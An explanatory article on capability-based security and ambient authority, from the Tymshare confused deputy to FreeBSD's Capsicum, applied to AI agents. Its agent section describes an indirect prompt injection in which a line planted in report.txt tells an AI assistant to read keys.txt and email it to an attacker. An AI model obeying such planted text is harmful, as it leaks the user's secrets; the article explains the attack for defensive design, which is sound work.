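# Capability-based security and ambient authority in AI agents exposed to prompt injection

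## Authority, capabilities and prompt injection

Capability-based security is an approach to access control, which determines which programs may act on which files, devices, network connections and other resources. In a capability system, a program can act on a resource only through a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies the resource and permits particular operations on it. Most everyday operating systems instead let a program name any resource, then allow or refuse the operation according to the user account the program runs under. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this kind of authority ambient, because the program exercises it without selecting it.

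The contrast between capability-based security and ambient authority goes back to the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s. It matters again because of AI agents, language models that act by repeatedly requesting operations from ordinary software. Agents read web pages, files and messages that strangers wrote, and text in this material can redirect what they do. The resulting harm depends heavily on what authority the agent has and how it exercises it.

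### One file, opened in two ways

Suppose a text editor has to change a file called report.txt. On a Unix system, it can call `open("report.txt")`. The name is a string that any program could produce. It carries no permission, and the editor presents no credential with it. The operating system finds the file and allows or refuses the call based on the rights of the account that runs the editor.

Alternatively, the program that launches the editor opens the file first and passes the editor a file descriptor, a small number such as 3. The editor then calls `write(3, ...)`. The number is an index into a table that the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, keeps for each running program. Entry 3 points to the open file and records whether the editor may read it, write it or both. The editor can't reach another file by guessing the number 4 if its table has no entry 4. A program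 that lacks the right to open a file by name can get a descriptor for it only by inheriting one from the process that started it or by being passed one explicitly, as UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe. Unix still lets the editor call `open()` on other files, so descriptors alone do not remove its ambient authority.

Designation means specifying which resource an operation applies to. In the first call, the string designates the file and the account's rights permit the write, so the operating system gets designation and permission from separate sources. In the second call, the descriptor provides both. *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), on the blog Habitat Chronicles, shows why the separation matters with the example of a user who picks a document in Microsoft Word's file dialog. The operating system gives Word the document's pathname, which Word passes back to open the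 file. Word could pass any other path, and the access check would establish only that the user may write to that file, not that the user chose it. If the dialog gave Word an open handle instead, the user would click in the same places, but Word would have access only to the chosen document.

A program's authority is the set of effects it can bring about, directly or through other programs. An editor with no network access still has some authority over the network if it can get a mail program to send a message. Authority is ambient when a program only has to name a resource to use it, because the system decides whether to allow access based on the program's identity or the account it runs under.

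### The access matrix

Textbooks often introduce both arrangements through the access matrix, a table that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described. Here is a small one, for two programs and three files:

| | report.txt | notes.txt | keys.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | read, write | read | none |
| Backup | read | read | read |

An access control list stores this table by column. The system keeps a list with report.txt showing that the editor may read and write it and the backup program may read it. A capability system stores the table by row, so the editor has two capabilities, one for reading and writing report.txt and one for reading notes.txt.

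Miller and colleagues argue that the two methods differ, although many people have concluded that they are equivalent because both record the same six cells. They argue that the matrix shows permissions at one moment and leaves out the rules for changing them. It also doesn't show which way the references point. An access list is stored with the file and refers to programs, so a program needs a separate set of names, such as pathnames, to refer to the file. With capabilities, the program holds the reference to the file, which can therefore also serve as the file's name.

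In practice, whether a program's authority is ambient depends on whether its requests name a resource with a string that the system must look up or with a reference that itself permits the operation. Storing rights by row does not change this. A system could keep a row of rights for the editor and search it whenever the editor supplied the string "report.txt", and the editor's authority would still be ambient.

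The two methods also tend to group programs differently. Access lists have to name their subjects, so administrators prefer subjects that are few and stable, usually user accounts. All the programs one person runs then share a single row of the matrix, whereas capability systems can give every running instance of a program its own row. This matters for least privilege, the principle of giving each program only the authority its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed it among eight design principles and valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Another of the eight, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object.

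### Making a reference unforgeable

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, the word "capability" entered computing in 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described a hypothetical supervisor for a computer that runs many programs at once. Each computation has a list of capabilities. Every entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read or execute it. The program refers to an entry by its position in the list. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder compared capabilities with access control lists, and their glossary defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to the object it names.

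One way to prevent programs from forging capabilities is to keep the capabilities in a kernel table and give programs only index numbers, as Dennis and Van Horn proposed and as Unix does with file descriptors. Hardware can provide a similar guarantee without a separate table. In *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of their paper, Saltzer and Schroeder describe a memory in which every word has an extra bit that marks it as a capability or as ordinary data. Ordinary store instructions mark the word they write as data, so a program cannot assemble a capability out of data.

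A memory-safe programming language offers a second way. In C++, a programmer can reach any address they choose by converting an integer into a pointer, which Java and similar languages forbid. An ordinary reference in such a language can then work as an object capability, which a program obtains only by creating the object or being given the reference. Habitat Chronicles adds a second condition, strong encapsulation, which prevents outside code from taking an object's private references. A single global library function that opens any file by name brings back ambient authority, even in an otherwise careful program.

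The third way is for an issuer to write the resource and the permitted operations into a certificate and sign it digitally. Any later change makes the signature invalid. This works between machines that share no kernel or programming language, but it does not prevent copying. In SPKI, the certificate system that Miller and colleagues take as their example, a holder may give a copy of the certificate to anyone.

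### Passing on, narrowing and withdrawing authority

When one program passes a capability to another, the recipient often needs less authority than the capability grants. Attenuation means deriving a new capability that permits less. In the 1966 design, a computation could give a subordinate computation the right to execute a segment without the right to read or write it, and it could never pass on a right that its own capability list did not imply. Minting creates authority that does not derive from an existing capability. For example, a successful `open("report.txt")` mints a file descriptor from a file name and the account's rights. Every capability system needs a component that mints capabilities, but a design that lets any program request any resource from that component by name still has ambient authority.

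Critics long held that capabilities, once issued, would spread without limit. In an influential 1984 argument, Boebert described a low-clearance program that writes one of its capabilities into shared memory, where a high-clearance program reads it and uses it to leak secrets to the lower level. Miller and colleagues answer that the attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can. Most capability systems keep the two separate. In an object-capability system, program A can give program B a reference to C only if A already has references to both, so two groups of objects with no path between them can never become connected. This answer applies better to capabilities held in kernel tables or as language references than to signed certificates, which are data and can be copied wherever data can go.

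Revocation, the withdrawal of access already granted, has also been contentious. Under an access control list, the owner deletes a user's name and that user's next attempt at access fails. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems* describes a user, Doe, who gives another user, Smith, a capability for a segment and then remembers that the segment contains confidential information. Doe cannot disable Smith's copy of the capability. He can destroy the segment, but then everyone else who uses it loses it too. To find out who else has access, he would have to search the whole system for copies of the capability.

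David Redell's thesis *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* addressed this conflict between free distribution and later withdrawal by proposing a level of indirection. The giver creates a forwarder, hands out a reference to it instead of to the resource, and keeps a switch that disconnects it. After disconnection, the recipient's reference and every copy of it stop working. Miller and colleagues consider this a full answer to the objection that capabilities are irrevocable. Saltzer and Schroeder judged that indirection made revocation systematic but helped only slightly with controlling copies or listing who had them. The two positions are compatible, because a forwarder allows revocation only if the giver set it up in advance, and it does not record who holds references.

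### One turn of an agent

A user might ask an agent to summarise report.txt and email the summary to a colleague, Dana. The harness (the ordinary software around the model) first assembles the context, which is the text the model will receive. The context contains the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. Many harnesses connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

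The model reads the context and only produces text, which can include a proposed tool call in a structured format, such as `read_file("report.txt")`. The harness parses the call, may check it, and runs the tool, commonly with the user's own account or a stored access token. It then appends the result, here the file's contents, to the context and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model answers without a tool call.

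The context thus fills up with text from several hands, and only some of them have any right to direct the agent:

| Text in the context | Who controls it | May it direct the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The developer | Yes |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool | Only if the supplier is trustworthy |
| User's request | The user | Yes |
| Tool results | Anyone who can write to the file, page or inbox | No |
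| Model's earlier output | The model, under the influence of all the text before it | Not safely, once untrusted text has entered |

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page or file, to redirect what the agent does. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation instead. For example, someone with write access to report.txt might add a line telling any AI assistant to read keys.txt and email its contents to an outside address. After the agent reads report.txt, the model may propose `read_file("keys.txt")` and then an email to the attacker.

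Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream. The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes, with markers between them. Developers train models to give some marked passages priority over others, which can make injections fail more often. But this training produces only a tendency, and every passage can still influence the output. The tagged memory of the 1970s gave a firmer guarantee because the hardware would not load an untagged word as a capability, whatever the word contained. A simple rule against following instructions in files would not be workable, because a user may reasonably ask an agent to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation.

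A model that follows the injected instruction still needs authority to do harm, and a harness with ambient authority supplies it. The tool `read_file` accepts any string and opens the file under the user's account. When the attacker's text names keys.txt, the access check passes because the user may read that file. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. If the harness instead holds, for this task, only a read capability for report.txt and a sending capability attenuated to Dana's address, the model can still propose to read keys.txt, but the harness has no reference with which to open it. The injected line could still make the model send Dana a false summary, because the task requires permission to write to her.

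Some harnesses keep their broad permissions and add per-call authorization, which checks before each call runs whether it is allowed with those argument values. For example, a rule might refuse any email whose recipient is not Dana. Such rules are harder to write when the user asks the agent to contact "the address given in the report", because the right value then comes from an untrusted file. The check may need provenance, a record of where each value came from. Alternatively, the harness can ask the user to approve each call. Habitat Chronicles describes experience with such prompts in desktop software as dismal, because people learn to click "yes" without thinking, but the essay gives no measurements.

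Researchers usually evaluate these defences by attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is met, and utility, the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes. Both measures are needed because an agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero but completes almost none of the user's tasks. Studies also define success differently, and one may count an attack as soon as the model proposes the harmful call while another counts it only when the harness executes the call. A capability design can reduce the number of harmful calls executed without reducing the number proposed, since it limits what the harness can carry out and does not change the model.

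## The Tymshare compiler and the confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is Norm Hardy's story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about a billing file lost at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy had already thought capabilities neat, and the incident convinced him that they were necessary. He called the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed, and a later copy of his article dates the events to about 1977. By 1988 he was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, so he was defending his own company's approach.

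### How a user overwrote the billing file

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. A compiler was kept in a directory called SYSX, and users started it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`. They could also give the name of a file to receive optional debugging output.

Tymshare's programmers later made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a name fixed in the compiler's code. To permit this, they marked the compiler's program file with a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory. According to the mailing-list post *Do capabilities work?*, the license also let the program read those files.

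SYSX also contained the file (SYSX)BILL, which held the system's billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed this because the compiler had a home files license. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing information, and Tymshare lost that data.

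Every check along the way gave the answer its designers intended:

| Question | Basis for the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| May this user run the compiler? | The compiler is a service for users | Yes |
| May the compiler write to (SYSX)STAT? | Home files license | Yes |
| May the compiler write to (SYSX)BILL? | Home files license | Yes |

The operating system would have refused if the user had tried to open (SYSX)BILL directly. But the request came from the compiler, so the system checked only the compiler's right to the file, which was sufficient.

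*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between distributed programs and AI agents, defines a confused deputy formally. Let *U* be a user, *D* a deputy, and (*o*, *r*) the right to perform operation *r* on object *o*. A confused deputy occurs when:

1. *U* does not have (*o*, *r*);
2. *D* does have (*o*, *r*);
3. *U* sends *D* a request;
4. *D* performs *r* on *o* as a consequence of that request.

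Writing to (SYSX)BILL meets all four conditions, but so does writing to (SYSX)STAT, since an ordinary user has no right to that file either and the compiler updates it because the user ran a job. The definition therefore also covers the service working as intended. According to Miller and colleagues, the fault was that the compiler used its right to write to the billing file for the wrong purpose.

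### Hardy's diagnosis and the attempted repairs

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmer wrote it. Hardy argued that it became wrong when Tymshare added the home files license, although nobody had changed that code. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". A user who ran the compiler lent it their own authority, which it was supposed to use for the debugging output. The license gave it authority over SYSX, which it was supposed to use for the statistics. Both kinds of authority were ambient, so a request to open a file contained only a name, and the compiler could not specify which authority to use.

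Hardy first considered adding checks to the compiler. It could refuse to write output to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but the name did not exist when the programmer wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and Tymshare would have to revise the compiler whenever it added another one.

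Each new clause in the operating system's rules that let programs open more files created security problems in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they required fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

He left it as an exercise to show that access control lists do not solve the problem. If Tymshare replaced the broad license with a list entry that let the compiler write to (SYSX)STAT and nothing else in the directory, the attack on the billing file would fail. But a user could still type `(SYSX)STAT` as the debugging file, and the compiler would overwrite its own statistics, because it needs permission to write there. Moving the billing file elsewhere would leave the same gap. The system could instead require both the user and the compiler to have the right to write. That would protect both files,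 but the compiler could no longer record statistics on an ordinary user's job. Narrower permissions limit the damage in this case, but the system still can't determine whose authority a particular write should use.

To fix the problem, Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by selecting one of its two authorities. A request to open (SYSX)BILL under the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system used separate mechanisms to control access to things other than files. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise the call, and the changes it required were spread across the system.

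In the mailing-list discussion *Is this a confused deputy?*, Karp (2025) reports that several people he has talked to are unconvinced by the compiler example, and that a common reaction is that the compiler should simply check the file name. He offers a simpler case, in which Alice keeps a file for each letter of the alphabet and puts each word in the files for the letters it contains. She asks Bob's service which files to update for a new word, and Bob maliciously names a different file, which Alice overwrites using her own permissions. Gernot Heiser replied that Alice has given Bob full authority over her data, which makes him a malicious trustee and not the cause of a confused deputy. Mike Stay thought the two cases were alike. He wrote that Alice could check each name, but that remembering to do so for every condition she wants to preserve is error-prone.

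Adding a check works in the simplest case, where a compiler with one statistics file can compare the user's string with that file's name. The check becomes harder to maintain as the compiler gains rights to more files or as files come to have several names, and each program that serves other users needs its own version.

### The same request with capabilities

In Hardy's capability version, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability to write to the statistics file, and the user passes it a second capability to write to the debugging output file. The compiler uses the first to record statistics and the second to write the debugging output. The compiler doesn't need either file's name, and the system can allow each write without looking up who requested it.

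A user who wants to overwrite the billing file now has to supply a capability for it and doesn't have one. The user can still type `(SYSX)BILL`, but the compiler treats it as ordinary text that carries no authority. The compiler also can't look the name up, because it has no capability for the SYSX directory.

People still type file names, so some program has to turn names into references. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, show why it matters which program does this, using two Unix commands that both copy a file:

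- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two strings to the copying program. The program must open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name.
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the shell, the program that interprets the user's commands, open both files first. `cat` receives two file descriptors and needs no other authority for the job.

If Tymshare had used the second arrangement, the user's shell would have tried to open (SYSX)BILL with the user's own rights and failed before the compiler received anything.

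Miller and colleagues separate two properties in this remedy. The first is the absence of ambient authority, which means that a program must select the authority it uses. The compiler could then keep the user's authority apart from its own, but only if it tracked the purpose of each. They compare a careless program, which can still be confused, to someone who tries every key on the ring at a locked door. The second property is that designating a resource always conveys the authority to use it. A user then cannot direct the compiler to a file the user has no right to write, because the reference in the request is itself the right.

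The compiler's author can still make a mistake, such as writing debugging output through the statistics capability. A write capability also doesn't check what a program writes. Stay pointed out that Bob, in Karp's example, could have capabilities for only the right files and still put the wrong words in them. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) says that capabilities solve the problem for a single call, but that a program working through many steps may hold authority from several unrelated sources at once and mix them.

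Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage, but he reported that his company's capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists. He gave no figures, but attributed the difference to capabilities replacing many separate naming and security mechanisms. He also warned that in some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms, the combined disadvantages outweighed the combined advantages.

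### Are capabilities equivalent to access lists?

If capabilities and access lists were equivalent, Hardy's story would show only that Tymshare had configured its system badly. Both record the same table of rights, the access matrix, and two further arguments support equivalence. Lampson suggested rules for changing the matrix and allowed its subjects to be individual processes instead of users, so an access-list system could give every run of the compiler its own identity and narrow set of rights. A programmer could also build either kind of system on top of the other. Miller and Shapiro accept this last point. They write that any system capable of universal computation can solve any solvable problem, so comparing what is possible in principle is useless, and the better question is how easily programmers can build the protections they need.

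Miller and colleagues answer the equivalence claim with seven properties that distinguish security models. Some of the differences they find are matters of practice, such as the lack of any access-list system they knew of that treated individual processes as separate subjects, though the access matrix allows it. They argue that access lists can never have one of the properties, the guarantee that designating a resource also conveys authority to use it. Under access lists, a program can use a resource's name, or pass it on, without having any right to the resource.

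Even if every run of the Tymshare compiler had its own identity, each run would need permission to write to (SYSX)STAT, and the user could still supply that file name as a string.

Rajani and colleagues later gave formal support to the claim that the two models differ. They defined a small programming language with two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks a program's rights when the program writes through a reference. Under the capability rules, it checks those rights when the program obtains a reference for writing, and blocks any reference the program would not be allowed to use.

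They proved that the access-control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow, but the converse is false. Suppose a program may write to location *r*1 but not *r*2, and it tries to store a reference to *r*2 inside *r*1. The access-control rules allow this because the program writes only to *r*1. The capability rules block it because the program may not obtain a reference for writing to *r*2. Both sets of rules prevent unauthorised writes, so the two models can enforce the same policy and still accept different programs. The proof concerns capability systems in which an explicit policy states which references each program may obtain, and many object-capability systems have no such policy.

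The equivalence claim thus holds for a snapshot of who may access what, and a programmer can make one kind of system imitate the other, but the claim fails for the property that would have stopped the attack on the compiler. Mark Miller remarked in a 2019 mailing-list post, *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, that most formal models of access control cannot describe a confused deputy. A table of rights, for instance, records that the compiler may write to the billing file but not whose request led to a particular write.

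### Can a capability system confine a program?

Confinement means preventing a program from passing on information or authority that it receives. In 1984, Boebert argued that capabilities could not do this. The argument concerned a military policy with two rules: a program may read only information classified at or below its own clearance, and it may write only to places classified at or above it. Together, the rules stop secrets from flowing to lower classification levels.

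In Boebert's attack, a trusted component issues capabilities to two programs strictly according to their clearances. Alice, the low-clearance program, may read and write a low memory segment. Bob, the high-clearance program, may read both the low segment and a high one but may write only to the high one. Alice stores her write capability in the low segment, and Bob reads it from there. Bob can then leak secrets by writing them to the low segment. No later check stops him, because having a capability is enough to use it.

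Kain and Landwehr (1987) extended the objection in *On Access Checking in Capability-Based Systems*, concluding that a system cannot enforce the military policy if programs may pass capabilities wherever they may copy data. Wallach and colleagues, in work on Java that Miller and colleagues quote, added the practical worry that any code that receives a capability must be trusted to take care of it, and that the number of programs to trust has no limit when programs arrive over a network.

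Miller and colleagues reply that most capability systems keep capabilities apart from data, so a program needs one right to read data and another to read capabilities. The trusted component therefore gives Bob the right to read data from the low segment but not the right to take capabilities out of it. Alice can still store her capability there, but Bob cannot retrieve it. This design fits Boebert's own definition of an unmodified capability machine, because capabilities remain the only mechanism that controls access to memory. Kain and Landwehr's result is compatible with the reply, since it concerns systems that treat copying capabilities like copying data.

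Miller and Shapiro show how the same principle can isolate a program from an untrusted supplier. Max has written a calculator, and Cassie wants to use it without letting it send her financial data back to him. Max gives her only the code, inside a component called a factory that they both trust. Code is data and carries no capabilities. When Cassie asks the factory for a working calculator, the new program starts with only the capabilities she supplies. If she gives it no network connection and no reference to anything of Max's, it has no authorised way to reach him.

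Cassie can also let two such programs communicate in one direction. She creates a shared variable that holds a whole number, gives one program an object that can only set it, and gives the other an object that can only read it. The first program can't send a capability through this channel because the setting object accepts only whole numbers. Cassie has to rely on the few lines of code in these two objects, but she doesn't need to inspect the programs themselves.

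Miller and Shapiro state two limits of this kind of confinement. It covers only the communication that the system's rules describe, not covert channels, such as a program signaling to another by varying how much processor time it uses. It also works only if Cassie starts the program herself. If Max offers the calculator as a service already running on his own computer, she cannot tell what it is connected to.

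### Withdrawing access through a forwarder

Miller and colleagues accept that nobody else can take a capability away from a program that has it, which is the basis of the objection about revocation. Chander, Dean and Mitchell concluded in 2001 that capabilities are trivial to pass on and infeasible to revoke. But Redell had already described a forwarder for revoking access in 1974, and it takes only a few lines of code.

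Suppose Alice wants a compiler to write to her file debug.txt during one job only. She uses a small function, written here in simplified code based on the version in *Paradigm Regained*:

```
make_forwarder(target):
    forwarder.write(text):  target.write(text)
    revoker.revoke():       target = nothing
    return forwarder, revoker
```

The function returns two objects that share the variable `target`. Alice calls it with her capability for debug.txt, gives the forwarder to the compiler and keeps the revoker. When the compiler calls `forwarder.write("line 10: missing bracket")`, the forwarder passes the text to the file. If the compiler gives the forwarder to a formatting program, that program can write to the file in the same way.

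When the job ends, Alice calls `revoker.revoke()`. The variable `target` no longer refers to the file, so later writes by the compiler and the formatting program fail, even though each program still has its capability for the forwarder. Alice's own capability continues to work, and anyone who received access to debug.txt by another route keeps that access. The forwarder also attenuates the authority Alice delegates, because it has no method for reading the file.

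The resource must not give its clients a direct reference to itself, since a program could keep using that reference after Alice disconnects the forwarder. Revocation does not undo earlier writes. Each use through a forwarder takes an extra step, so long chains of forwarders could slow down a system. Karger raised this concern in 1988 and suggested that hardware could store the result of following the chain. According to Miller and colleagues, both KeyKOS and a later system, EROS, used this optimisation.

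Karger and Herbert's 1984 objection is harder to answer. A security officer investigating a compromised file needs to know who has access to it, so Karger and Herbert proposed giving the officer a list of every program with permission. For debug.txt, that list would include Alice and the forwarder but neither the compiler nor the formatting program. Miller and Shapiro respond that a list of direct permissions is the wrong basis for judging authority, which also depends on how programs behave. Their point applies to access lists too, since a program on the list can relay a file's contents to one that is not. But to find out who could write to debug.txt, the officer would still have to understand what the forwarder does and trace everyone who received it.

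### Systems that the replies do not cover

Miller and colleagues defend object capabilities, which they regard as the true capability model because all the major capability systems they knew of used it. They concede that the claims about confinement and revocation are both correct for a different model, in which capabilities work like physical keys that people can copy and give to anyone. Jonathan Shapiro (2020), in *Musing on the key metaphor*, a mailing-list thread, later called the key "a troubled metaphor" for a capability. Several real mechanisms fall between the two models, and Miller and colleagues assess them separately:

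| Mechanism | Can it confine a program? | Can the giver withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Object capabilities, as in KeyKOS and EROS | Yes | Yes, through a forwarder |
| Unix file descriptors | Unclear | Depends on the case |
| SPKI certificates | No | Possible in principle, but they knew of no practical use |
| POSIX capabilities | Unclear | No |

File descriptors resemble object capabilities, but Unix uses access lists to control the sockets through which programs pass them to each other. Whether a program can be confined therefore depends on how the administrator has set those lists. A descriptor can also refer to a pipe, which is a channel to another process. That process can forward simple reads and writes, but not operations such as jumping to a position in a file.

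POSIX capabilities share little with the others except the name. They are a fixed set of flags, each granting a broad power over the whole system, such as changing the owner of any file. No flag grants permission to write to one particular file, so the flags alone could not have given the Tymshare compiler access to only its statistics file.

Boebert's attack also still works against password capability systems, such as the distributed operating system Amoeba, where a capability is a hard-to-guess string of bits. Any channel that carries data can carry such a string, and the system cannot detect that a program has passed on authority. Some password systems added protections against this. SPKI certificates, which holders can copy freely, have the same weakness.

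## Capsicum: replacing ambient authority in Unix

Unix file descriptors already work much like capabilities, but they restrict a program little while it can also open any file by its path. Capsicum extends Unix so that a program can give up opening files by path and keep its descriptors. Watson, Anderson and colleagues built it on FreeBSD, a free version of Unix. *Capsicum* (2010) presented it as a way to bring capabilities to a widely used operating system without converting every program at once. FreeBSD 9.0 included it as an experimental option, and the standard kernel has contained it since version 10.0, according to Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Capsicum* web page.

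### Capability mode

A program enters capability mode by calling `cap_enter()`. The kernel sets a permanent flag on the process, and child processes inherit it. The kernel then refuses requests that identify a resource by a global name, which is a name any process could use. Watson and colleagues list eleven sets of such names in FreeBSD, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses. A call to `open("/etc/passwd")` fails even if the user may read that file. The process keeps the descriptors it already has, and other processes can send it more.

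Finding every global name takes continuing work. The `sysctl` system call reads and sets about 3,000 system parameters, and the designers reviewed them and allowed about 30. As recently as June 2026, FreeBSD developers added capability-mode checks to the calls that read and change a process's priority.

An ordinary descriptor also permits more than it appears to, since a process can use even a read-only descriptor to change a file's permissions. Capsicum therefore gives each descriptor a mask of permitted operations, chosen from about sixty. A program can remove operations from a mask but cannot add any, so masks provide attenuation. The kernel checks the mask in the one function that turns a descriptor number into an open file, so no system call can bypass the check.

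A descriptor can also refer to a directory. If descriptor 4 refers to `/lib`, then `openat(4, "libc.so.7")` opens a file in that directory, while `openat(4, "../etc/passwd")` fails. The program still uses names, but the kernel resolves them only within directories the program has capabilities for. The 2010 version refused every path containing `..`, because two cooperating processes could otherwise have moved directories during a lookup and reached files outside the permitted ones.

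### Converting tcpdump

The program tcpdump records network traffic and prints it in readable form. Its packet-parsing code has a long history of security flaws, and anyone who can send a packet to the network can supply its input. On ordinary Unix, an attacker who takes control of that code gets all the authority of the account running tcpdump, which is often the administrator's.

Watson and colleagues put tcpdump into capability mode with two added lines, a call to `cap_enter()` and a check that it succeeded, just before the loop that reads packets. Dawidek (2013), in *svn commit*, made a fuller conversion for the copy that ships with FreeBSD. When a user asks tcpdump to save traffic to a file, the converted program does roughly this:

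```
device = open("/dev/bpf")           # source of captured packets
limit(device, read, get_statistics)
output = open("traffic.pcap")
limit(output, write, seek)
cap_enter()
repeat: read a packet from device, interpret it, write to output
```

If a malformed packet now gives an attacker control of tcpdump, the attacker cannot open the user's private keys, connect to another computer or send a signal to another process. But the attacker can read passing traffic and overwrite the capture file, including packets already recorded, because tcpdump needs those rights for its job. If the user asked tcpdump to start a new file every hour, it also has a descriptor for the destination directory, with rights to create, truncate and write files, so the attacker could damage other files there. Dawidek's change also did not restrict the terminal descriptors, whereas Watson and colleagues had removed the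 right to read from the terminal because reading from it can reveal what the user types.

The tcpdump program uses its ambient authority only before it calls `cap_enter()`, and it has not read any packets by then, so the sender of a packet cannot influence which files it opens. The person who runs the command still can, so a version of tcpdump with more authority than that person could be a confused deputy, as the Tymshare compiler was. Opening files before reading untrusted input suits AI agents poorly, because they often choose their next file after reading text from a stranger.

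### A helper process for later requests

Some programs cannot open everything they need before entering capability mode. By default, tcpdump uses the domain name system (DNS) to replace numeric network addresses with host names. The standard C library opens the DNS configuration file, `/etc/resolv.conf`, only at the first name lookup. By then tcpdump is in capability mode, so the call fails. Dawidek's first version therefore entered capability mode only if the user had turned off name lookups with `-n`. It also stayed out of capability mode if the user gave it a list of further capture files to open or another program to run on finished capture files.

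FreeBSD's solution is Casper, a helper process that stays outside capability mode and acts on a program's behalf. Before calling `cap_enter()`, the program opens a channel to Casper, uses it to obtain a second channel to one service, and closes the first. The second channel is a descriptor, so it keeps working in capability mode. In December 2013 Dawidek connected tcpdump to the DNS service this way and restricted the channel to reverse lookups, in which tcpdump sends an address and the helper queries DNS and returns the name.

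A helper can also return open descriptors. FreeBSD's *LIBCASPER(3)* lists a service that opens files named on a program's command line. The program registers those names before entering capability mode, then requests each file when it is ready to process it. This resembles the Unix shell opening files for `cat`, except that the files can be opened one at a time while the program runs.

The program's authority now depends on which requests the helper fulfills. FreeBSD's network service gives a program unrestricted access to the network unless the program requests limits. Even reverse lookups leave a small gap, because a compromised tcpdump could encode stolen data in the addresses it looks up, and an attacker who runs the name server for those addresses would see the queries.

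If tcpdump cannot reach its helper, Casper, and the user has not turned lookups off, Dawidek's code prints a warning and keeps running outside capability mode. On a kernel built without Capsicum, it does the same without the warning. The program still works in both cases, but an exploit once again gives the attacker the account's full authority.

### What the conversions cost

Watson and colleagues converted four programs, and the number of lines depended mainly on how each program was already organised:

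| Program | What they changed | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | Entered capability mode before the packet loop, then narrowed the terminal descriptors | 2, or about 10 with the narrowing |
| dhclient, which obtains a network address | Added capability mode to an existing unprivileged process | 2 |
| gzip, which compresses files | Moved compression into a new sandboxed process | 409, about 16% of the program |
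| Chromium, Google's open-source web browser | Added capability mode to its existing page-rendering processes | About 100 |

dhclient and Chromium needed few lines because their developers had already divided them into processes that exchange messages. gzip had no such division. Its main process now opens the input and output files with the user's authority and passes the two descriptors to a second process, which does the compression and can reach nothing else in the file system. Most of the 409 lines package the messages between the two.

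At first the divided gzip ran faster than the original because the researchers had not passed the user's chosen compression level to the second process, which compressed at a different level. The compiler reported no error because the level was a global variable that existed in both processes.

The two-line changes left the conversions slightly incomplete. dhclient's sandboxed process could still write arbitrary messages to the system log, alter its record of network addresses and use a raw network socket. FreeBSD later tightened these rights. According to the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, the process can no longer send UDP packets to arbitrary destinations, and it can overwrite the address record but not read it.

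Capsicum added little overhead on the researchers' test machine, a 1.86 GHz Intel server. Reading, writing or inspecting a file through a masked descriptor took about 0.06 microseconds longer than through an ordinary one. That added 10.2% to a call that only inspects a file and 4.4% to a read of 10,000 bytes. Calling `cap_enter()` took 1.2 microseconds, about half the time of the two calls that traditional Unix sandboxes use. The researchers could not measure any slowdown in tcpdump or dhclient.

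Starting a new process took far longer. Each run of the converted gzip took an extra 2.37 milliseconds regardless of file size. That accounted for most of the run time for a one-byte file, but at about 512 kilobytes the run times of the converted and original versions were within 5% of each other.

### Chromium's sandboxes compared

Chromium let the researchers compare Capsicum with other mechanisms in the same program. The browser interprets each page in a renderer process, which handles untrusted content and should have little access to the user's files. In 2010 its developers used a different sandbox on each operating system, with three on Linux:

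| System and mechanism | Lines of code | Main weakness the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, access control lists | 22,350 | No protection for network connections or USB sticks in the FAT format |
| Linux, `chroot` | 605 | Restricts files but not the network, and needs a helper with full system privilege |
| Mac OS X, Seatbelt | 560 | Broad rights, in a policy kept apart from the code |
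| Linux, SELinux | 200 | All renderers share one set of rights, including reading every file in `/etc` |
| Linux, Seccomp | 11,301 | Its policy permits reading any file |
| FreeBSD, Capsicum | 100 | Needs a program already divided into processes |

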